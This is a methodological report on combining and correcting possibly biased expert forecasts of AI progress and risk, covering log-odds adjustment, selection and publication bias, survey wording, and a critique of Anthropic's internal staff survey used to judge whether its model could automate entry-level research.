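# Combining and Correcting Expert Forecasts of AI When the Experts May Be Biased

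## Whose forecasts are combined, and what bias means

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and what harm they may cause. Governments use them to decide when to regulate, companies to plan spending, and researchers to choose what to work on. Much of what is being forecast has never happened before, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgement as well as past data.

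The experts disagree, and many of them have something to gain or lose from being believed. A decision-maker who asks for forecasts will usually get them from three groups. Lab staff work for a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Outside experts know AI or its effects but do not work for such a company. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed the available forecasts and concluded that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". That is roughly the right starting point for working out what the weaknesses are and how much to adjust for each.

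### How far apart the forecasts are

Most headline forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and must cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

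The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the main machine-learning venues. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and separately when it would be possible to automate every occupation.

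The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts narrower events. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

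| Forecasters and date of answers | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Same panel, superforecasters | Same | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | All tasks | 50% by 2042 |
| Same survey | All occupations | 50% by 2098 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
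| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |

The 2027 and 2050 dates refer to different events under different conditions, so the gap between them does not measure disagreement. The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert puts the chance of that at 80% (strictly, 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists). Multiplying the two medians, 50% and 80%, is rough but good enough here, and it gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The date by which AGI is as likely as not then moves to the late 2050s.

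Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. Two questions in the AI Impacts survey, one about tasks and one about occupations, produced answers 56 years apart, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The survey's designers say the reason is unclear. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, using a less demanding definition of AGI, and that 22.3% said AGI already exists. The sample is small, but it is very unlikely that those respondents and the 2050 experts are talking about the same thing.

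The group labels also don't predict who will give early dates and who will give late ones. The November authors count as outside experts, and their dates are among the earliest. In one of its nearer-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028 and the median expert 2030.

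### An invented example and the scale it needs

Real forecasts rarely answer the same question, so from here on this report uses an invented example. An official has to judge whether AI systems will reach a defined automated-coding milestone by the end of 2028. Asked exactly that question, lab staff say 70%, outside experts say 30% and superforecasters say 15%. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and their order is not evidence of which group expects faster progress.

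A probability of 15% means that the forecaster thinks the event is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 3 red balls and 17 white ones. Percentages are easy to read but awkward to adjust. If the official believes that all three groups give estimates that are too high and subtracts 20 percentage points from each, the superforecasters' estimate falls from 15% to minus 5%, but a probability can't be negative.

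Log-odds avoid this. Take the probability p that the event happens, divide it by the probability that it does not, and take the natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, an even chance is 0. The lab staff's 70% is ln(0.70/0.30), or about +0.85, the outside experts' 30% is about −0.85, and the superforecasters' 15% is about −1.73. The official can subtract the same amount from each and convert the results back to probabilities. Subtracting 0.85 turns 70% into 50%, 30% into about 15.5%, and 15% into about 7%. The corrected estimates always stay between 0 and 1, and the same shift changes a probability by fewer percentage points near 0 or 1, where a few points matter more.

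Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If lab staff had earlier given a 70% chance to each of 20 milestones and were well calibrated, about 14 should have arrived on time. If only 10 did, their stated 70% corresponded to a probability of about 50%, which is the same gap of 0.85 in log-odds.

Twenty milestones is a small sample, though. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 10 or fewer successes about 5% of the time by chance, assuming the milestones were independent. AI milestones are not, since one good model can reach several at once. A single outcome gives the official even less evidence. If the coding milestone arrives in 2028, the superforecasters' 15% may still have been sensible, because events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

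A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative. Someone who gives every milestone the historical average rate of success can be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which milestones are more likely to be met.

### Directional bias, noise and missing information

The benchmark for each estimate is the probability that a careful person would give if they had all the evidence that existed at the time. An estimate can differ from this benchmark for three reasons. One is directional bias, an error that tends the same way across many forecasts. Another is noise, which varies unsystematically from one forecast to the next because, for example, a respondent is tired, rounds a number or misreads the question. The third is that the forecaster lacked some of the evidence.

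Averaging treats these errors very differently. Let the directional bias be b and the typical size of the noise s, both in log-odds. If the noise is independent from person to person, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

With b = 0.5 and s = 1, one forecaster's typical miss is about 1.12. Averaging 25 forecasters reduces it to 0.54, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.51. Surveying more forecasters cannot bring it below 0.5, because the bias term does not depend on n.

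Missing information is a different problem. Combining forecasts can recover much of the evidence when each forecaster holds a separate piece, but a larger panel will not supply a crucial piece that none of them holds. The AI Futures forecasts changed over three months in response to an estimate that asking more people at the start would not have produced. In August the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and all of them moved the milestone to 2027.

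But the episode also shows how hard it is to tell the kinds of error apart. Even the group's most aggressive August model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The group may have been unlucky, its model may have predicted too little speed-up all along, or METR may have overestimated the rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group looked for a fault in its model and reached no strong conclusion.

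Surveys have the same problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in its experts' forecasts was uncertainty within each person and half was disagreement between people. That disagreement is an unknown mixture of noise, private knowledge and differing biases.

The official cannot tell from the 70% alone why lab staff gave that figure. They may have watched an unreleased model pass an internal test, in which case they are right and everyone else lacks information, or they may have joined a lab because they already expected fast progress. An official who treats the whole gap between 70% and 30% as bias will ignore whatever the lab staff know. 80,000 Hours says company leaders are plainly selected for optimism and have funds to raise, but also that they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been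 among the most accurate about recent progress, if somewhat too optimistic.

### Where a directional bias comes from

Even if every member of a panel is honest and careful, the panel's forecasts can lean one way because of who entered the field or agreed to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for the probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023, though question wording and the two-year gap also contributed to the difference.

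Bias can also come from sincere misjudgement, when a person believes a number that is wrong. Estimates of coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, probably include one biased upward by misjudgement and another biased downward by selection. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues cited a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a geometric mean of 4. The forecasters suspected that the staff were overestimating, but did not suggest that anyone was lying. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2.

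The staff figures had risen from 1.25 to 4 over seven months. He also pointed out that if the staff exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, the level is wrong but the growth rate is still right. The growth rate would be wrong only if the exaggeration grew over time.

The remaining cause of bias is deliberate shading, in which the adviser believes one number and reports another to influence the decision. Correcting for it can lead the adviser to exaggerate more. Suppose lab staff say 70% and the official, judging their forecasts too high, subtracts 0.85 in log-odds and works with 50%. If the staff sincerely believed 70%, they will say 70% next time too, and the correction will still work. But if they privately believed 50% and said 70% because they wanted the official to act on 70%, they can report 84.5% once they learn of the discount, and the official's correction will turn that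 back into 70%. Whether real advisers do this, and how far, depends on what they lose by exaggerating, which the theory of strategic advice treats in detail.

Bias that comes from how the experts were selected also doesn't change when forecasts are corrected for it, as long as the selection method stays the same. If the next panel is recruited differently, applying the old correction may be worse than applying none.

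A forecaster's bias can be sincere and still come from self-interest. Someone whose shares are worth more if AI advances quickly may come to honestly believe that it will. They will not adjust their forecast to offset the official's discount the way someone exaggerating on purpose would, but their bias might fade if they no longer held the shares.

### Which way the interests point

A stake is what an adviser gains or loses from the decision that the forecast influences. Lab staff's stake plausibly pushes their estimates of capability up, since impressive forecasts attract investors, customers and recruits, but it may not push all their estimates up. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what lab leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence, although that gap can be read in the same two ways as the official's 70%.

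On danger, by contrast, companies are usually suspected of understatement, because admitting to a serious hazard invites delay and regulation. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of downplaying the potential power of what they are building, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the post that Zeteo reproduced in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private. Outsiders cannot check this one man's account of private conversations. If he is right, the public statements of lab staff understate how dangerous they believe AI is.

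Critics accuse the same companies of the reverse. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in May 2025 that Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei habitually put out "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". In October 2025 he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that sides with Sacks, collects these quotations. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, some executives and investors argue more mildly that the warnings could protect the largest companies from competition, whatever the intention. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Moreno accused Amodei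 of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) lists the motives that critics allege (hyping the product, distracting from present harms, capturing the regulator) and calls all these accusations clearly false. He points to the AI Impacts survey, whose 1,580 respondents were by his account mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. He also argues that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be remarkably stupid.

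The point about timing is the best of the three, because a belief that someone voiced before the stake existed cannot have come from the stake. But executives could now be choosing the timing and wording of sincere warnings to suit the business, and nothing in Alexander's list rules that out. The survey shows that the worry can be explained without a commercial motive, but not that it is proportionate, since academics and lab staff could share the same mistake. The history also contains a selection effect. If people who already thought AI would be enormously powerful went on to found AI companies, their forecasts would lean high even if nobody deliberately distorted them.

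Lab staff have differing interests. Those who speak most openly about extinction often work on safety, and their teams' budgets and standing depend partly on others taking the danger seriously. Their estimates of the risk also differ widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several: above 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, about 50% with no stated horizon from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reportedly 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of an interview to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

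Leaving the labs out does not produce a disinterested panel. A safety researcher at a charity has a career that is easier to justify if the risk is high, although anyone mainly after money could find easier work. A sceptic who has spent ten years telling audiences that the technology is overrated would damage their reputation by saying otherwise. An investor in small AI companies who complains of regulatory capture would lose money under the rules in question. Almost anyone can be suspected of bias in this way, and choosing a different motive can reverse the direction of the suspected bias. So the official can use a list of stakes to decide whose numbers to check first, but cannot use it to determine even whether the 70% forecast should be corrected up or down.

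## Choosing the experts and asking the question

Before correcting any forecast, the official has to decide whom to ask, what to find out about them and how to word the question. These choices limit what later corrections can do. If no lab staff take part, or if half the panel interprets the milestone differently from the other half, no formula will recover the missing answers.

### Who joins the field and who answers

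People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it. An older analysis, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, argues that if part of that expectation comes from temperament rather than knowledge, the field will forecast earlier dates than randomly chosen people would after learning the same facts. The same bias should recur within the field, because the AI researchers who choose to work on AGI are likely to be the ones who think it is near.

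To estimate the size of the selection bias, AI Impacts compared groups in a collection of predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field, although those samples were small and hard to classify. AI Impacts treated each gap as a rough upper limit on the selection bias, because other likely causes, such as wishful thinking, would also make enthusiasts give early dates.

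It also attributed most of each gap to error in the smaller group. Suppose a tenth of AI researchers work on AGI, they forecast dates 20 years earlier than the others do, and the average date across the whole field is correct. The AGI researchers' dates are then 0.9 × 20 = 18 years too early, and the others' are 2 years too late.

The weak point of comparing subfields is the assumption that the field as a whole is right on average. If everyone in AI gives dates that are 15 years too early, the comparison will not reveal it. The gap between subfields may come from expertise rather than bias. People who work on AGI might know more about it, and AI Impacts concedes that this explanation is hard to rule out. Likewise, the official can tell from the gap between 70% and 30% that at least one group is wrong, but not which one.

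Selective publication also biases public predictions toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five write about something else. The median of all ten predictions is about 2050, but the median of the five public ones is in the 2020s. People also talk more about events they think are close, and publishers prefer alarming claims.

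Surveys should suffer less from this. Answering takes little effort, people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and anonymous answers are a poor way to promote a view. AI Impacts found that median dates were earlier in public statements than in surveys, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate.

Surveys also filter experts, though, because most people don't answer. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) contacted 4,866 economists, AI industry professionals and AI policy professionals, and 147 of them, or about 3%, completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, so the low rate is not surprising. About 70% of the superforecasters, whom the organisers already knew, completed it.

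At a 3% response rate, a small difference between groups in willingness to answer can heavily skew the sample. Suppose half of the people invited expect fast progress and half expect slow progress. If 4% of the first group and 2% of the second answer, two-thirds of the respondents will expect fast progress.

Organisers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of people who answered less often. The economists who responded were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted them by experience and continent. This made the economists' growth forecasts somewhat more conservative and their forecasts of labour-force participation more extreme. They did not reweight the AI industry and policy groups, which were too small, and they warn readers to treat those results as describing the people recruited, not the wider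 profession. Reweighting only corrects for traits that the organisers can see, so it would not help if optimists of every age and continent were keener to answer.

### What panels find when they compare groups

The 2050 date for AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. At launch in 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

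Industry experts do not appear to be much more bullish about AI progress than academics. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences may be real. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from the experts in 69% of forecasts, predicted less progress in 26% and predicted more in 4%.

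Unfortunately, "industry" in LEAP does not mean lab staff. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. The other 56 would hide a difference between the 20 and everyone else. Even a direct comparison would be weak. Suppose individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and compare 20 lab staff with 200 other experts. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

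√(1/20 + 1/200) ≈ 0.23

and a gap needs to be about twice that, 0.46, to count as statistically significant. If the others averaged 50%, lab staff would have to average above 61% or below 39% before anyone could be confident that they differed at all. A ten-point lean would usually go undetected.

Karger and colleagues recruited more directly from the companies, sampling research and engineering staff from organisations behind frontier models, organisations with top-scoring models and highly funded AI start-ups. Their final sample included 27 of these staff, but most of their analyses pool this group with 25 policy professionals as "AI experts". The table gives the median forecasts of annual US economic growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

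| Group and number answering | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 64 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, 47 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, 35 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public, 261 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14.0% chance on average and superforecasters 12.6%. The groups nearly agreed about growth until Karger and colleagues told them to assume rapid progress. AI experts then forecast about 1.5 times as much growth as economists did. Forecasts varied more within groups than between them. For example, the middle half of AI experts gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%.

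So knowing only that a forecaster is an economist or an AI expert tells an official rather little about what that person will predict. Neither study shows that lab staff agree with everyone else, because neither looks at enough of them separately.

### The leaders' statements

The heads of AI companies have made very different forecasts from either panel. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would outdo almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, giving five to ten years in August 2025. Karger and colleagues note that Amodei has also suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median respondent in each of the groups they surveyed expected only small declines in labour-force participation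 by 2030, about what demographic change would produce anyway.

The LEAP experts were similarly restrained. On average, they gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario by 2030. That scenario matches only some of the leaders' claims, and the wording of the question later needed correcting. The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. In the white paper by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics. Someone who thought AI would match Nobel laureates by 2027 would presumably have given a higher chance.

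This contrast is good evidence that an official who takes forecasts from interviews with chief executives will get far more aggressive ones than a broad panel would give, but it is poor evidence about why. The leaders differ from the panellists in seniority, access to unreleased models and how much they stand to gain. They also speak under their own names and choose which predictions to make, while the panellists answer whatever the organisers ask. The publication filter could explain some of the gap, and real information could explain some of it. The leaders' loose definitions also make the size of the gap hard to judge.

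It would also be wrong to assume that the leaders' forecasts match those of their staff. A chief executive could expect AGI next year even if a thousand engineers at the company gave forecasts close to the LEAP median. The official could learn more by asking leaders, ordinary lab staff and outside experts the same defined question and letting them answer anonymously.

### Should insiders count for more?

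The argument for giving lab staff extra weight is that they may have already seen an unreleased model do things that outside experts are still trying to predict.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against deferring to insiders, saying that outsiders have equal expertise and weaker incentives to exaggerate. The claim about expertise is plausible, but it only partly rebuts the case for insiders, which is that they have more information.

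The information is most useful for forecasts about the next model and the next few months, and it loses value once the public can use the model. It is much less useful for a forecast about 2050, because nobody has seen the relevant systems yet.

People who see a model first can still misjudge it. When Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally, staff made several claims that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic adds that it checked only the positive claims, so its checks could not have found contributions that staff had underrated.

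The official can therefore ask lab staff for their observations as well as their probabilities. Other experts can question and use an observation such as "The model finished nine of our ten hardest internal projects." If confidentiality stops the staff from sharing such observations, the official has to decide how far to trust a probability given without reasons.

### Interests and anonymity

It is best to record the experts' interests before anyone answers, because afterwards people may look for motives behind the numbers they dislike. A useful record covers current and recent employers, equity and whether it has vested, research funding, and public commitments such as a book or a well-known bet. It also helps to note whether each expert stated their view before acquiring the interest.

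Organisers have interests as well. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to set up an AI expert panel, from the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. The same funder paid for the five-group study. Readers would want to know this, as they would if an AI company had paid, though it doesn't make either result suspect. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour whatever they forecast, plus prizes for the best explanations, so the payment itself gave nobody a reason to skew their forecasts.

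Anonymity protects lab staff who disagree with their employer and sceptics who have privately changed their minds. But if anonymity is complete, nobody can later check which forecasters were accurate or whether shareholders answered differently. The sensible compromise is for an organiser outside the experts' companies to know who gave each answer and publish only group results.

### How the wording moves the answer

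AI Impacts' surveys have twice found a large gap between the 50% dates for all tasks and for all occupations. The gap was 56 years in the December 2024 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, where the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The date for all tasks moved by only five years between the two surveys.

The form of the question also affects the answers. The official can ask how likely the milestone is by a fixed year, such as the end of 2028, or ask for the year by which it reaches a fixed probability, such as 50%. AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions, and those who received fixed probabilities tended to give earlier dates, though a perfectly consistent person would give matching answers to both. Neither version is obviously right, so the official could give each to half of every group. Using one version for lab staff and the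 other for outside experts would create a gap between the groups even if they held the same views.

Questions about uplift have a similar problem. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished how fast people finish tasks from the value of what they produce, and thinks answers about speed are likely to be higher. Someone who works twice as fast may spend the time saved on tasks that were barely worth doing. Asking about value is therefore better, but respondents find value harder to think about, so their answers may be noisier.

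### Letting experts see each other's answers

Experts who never talk can't correct each other's misunderstandings or share useful evidence, but if they talk before answering, junior people may follow senior ones. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to keep the benefit of discussion while avoiding this deference. Researchers modelling the cyber risk from AI used it in 2025.

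An invented example of such a question is "How likely is a moderately skilled attacker to break into a small company's network with help from a certain AI model?"

1. **Investigate.** Five experts read the same background material and answer alone. They say 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%, which averages 26%.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the answers without names and asks for reasons. It turns out that the expert who said 60% had assumed the attacker already had a password. Another mentions a recent attack that the expert who said 10% had not heard of.
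3. **Estimate.** Everyone answers again in private. The 60% becomes 25%, the 10% becomes 20%, and the other three stay put.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator averages the second answers and gets 21%. Nobody has to agree to that figure.

In the discussion, the experts cleared up a misreading and shared a piece of evidence. Discussion would not have removed a bias that all five had, for instance because they all sold security software. It also works less well for lab staff who cannot describe what they have seen. The official should keep the first answers, because they show what the experts thought before they influenced each other.

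### Sixteen members of Anthropic's staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. In the model's system card, which describes its capabilities and safety testing, Anthropic wrote that it based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

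The question was whether three months of improvements to the tools and software around the model could, with over 50% probability, turn it into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with these, such as very low estimates of their own uplift. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and the headline result became 0 of 16.

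Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but for this one Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. It reasoned that heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. The median respondent reported a productivity gain of 100%, and answers ranged from 30% to 700%.

In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

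METR's most important objection is that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 45% chance of automating entry-level researchers within three months would all have ticked it, and the company would have reported the same 0 of 16, even though a 45% chance is not a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

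METR thought the survey's wording could also nudge staff towards understating the model's capabilities. The title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Because of its own experiments on developer productivity, METR also doubted that people are well calibrated about how AI affects their work.

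Asking people to clarify their answers is good practice if the organiser does it evenly. Karger and colleagues ran consistency checks on every participant and invited anyone they flagged to revise, which changed the group forecasts very little. Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, which biases the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 staff believe the model meets the threshold, 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Three believers and three non-believers then say yes, so the first count is six. If follow-up with those six corrects every mistake, it removes the three mistaken yeses but misses the believer who mistakenly said no, so the final count is three instead of four.

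METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff, but it saw only summaries of them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in this kind of internal survey.

One of the five never directly answered the question when Anthropic followed up. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

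The sample size was a lesser problem. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all said no, up to about 17% of the company's technical staff could still have believed yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR agreed with the low rating for other reasons. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Outsiders could see most of that evidence. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, but the agreement still belongs in any record of interests.

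For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had before, but this time it published the answers without one. The share of worrying answers was slightly lower than in the first count for Opus 4.6 (five in 18 against five in 16), even though Mythos Preview was the more capable model. The samples are too small for the difference to mean anything, but the lack of a clear increase suggests that the survey was not very sensitive to differences in capability. Anthropic based its conclusion about Mythos Preview mainly on its daily use of the model, and said it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

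## Measuring how past forecasts missed

The official still has forecasts of 70%, 30% and 15%, and no good reason yet to adjust any of them. Listing the experts' stakes can't settle which way each one leans, and careful recruiting only reduces the effect of bias. The best remaining evidence is how similar people did on earlier questions about AI. There is a fair amount of this evidence, but it is mixed.

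### Building an error record

An error record compares old forecasts with what happened. To build one, the official first collects resolved questions, meaning forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. The official should include every resolved question that a group answered, because people remember spectacular misses more readily than dull near-hits.

Each error then needs a sign, here positive if the forecaster expected more than happened and negative if the forecaster expected less. Many published records leave the sign out. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few forecasters are so open about their misses, but an official can't tell from this tally whether to adjust the next forecast up or down. A yearly list of things that will happen also tends to miss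 in one direction, because nobody grades the surprises that weren't on it.

The size of an error needs a scale. For amounts such as revenue, the ratio works well:

error = ln(forecast / outcome)

A forecast of half the outcome scores −0.69, and one of double the outcome scores +0.69. For percentages, such as test scores, the equivalent measure is the difference in log-odds between forecast and outcome.

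Errors in probability forecasts are harder to measure, because one outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast of 30% was right. If forecasters gave a probability distribution over possible values, the official can check where the outcome fell in it. Outcomes exceed a calibrated forecaster's 90th percentile about one time in ten. If they do so much more often, the forecasts are too low.

The last step is to sort the errors by group, quantity and how far in advance the forecast was made. Otherwise, errors with opposite signs cancel in the average, and a badly biased set of forecasts looks unbiased.

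Scoring only resolved questions is a serious problem for AI forecasts, because it can make forecasters look too cautious when they aren't. A question such as "In what year will AI do X?" can resolve early only if X happens early. Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones an even chance of arriving by 2030, and they are perfectly calibrated. By 2026, two of the ten have arrived. The resolved questions then include only those two, both ahead of the forecasters' median date, so the forecasters look too cautious. Scoring the probability they gave each of the ten milestones of arriving by 2026 avoids this bias, because it also counts the eight that didn't arrive.

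### The 2022 tournament

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It rewarded 169 superforecasters and domain experts (specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other fields) for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

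Four of the questions concerned AI performance. Three were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

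| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These appear to be the chances each group gave of AI doing at least as well as it did. If so, a calibrated group would average about 50% over many such results. Both groups' estimates were too low, the superforecasters' by far more. The 2.3% in the olympiad row is very low for something that happened, even though the row makes the miss look a little worse than it was. The question asked what year AI would win, so it could only have resolved by mid-2025 if AI won early.

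Four results are also fewer than they seem, since the same few years of progress in language models pushed up all of them.

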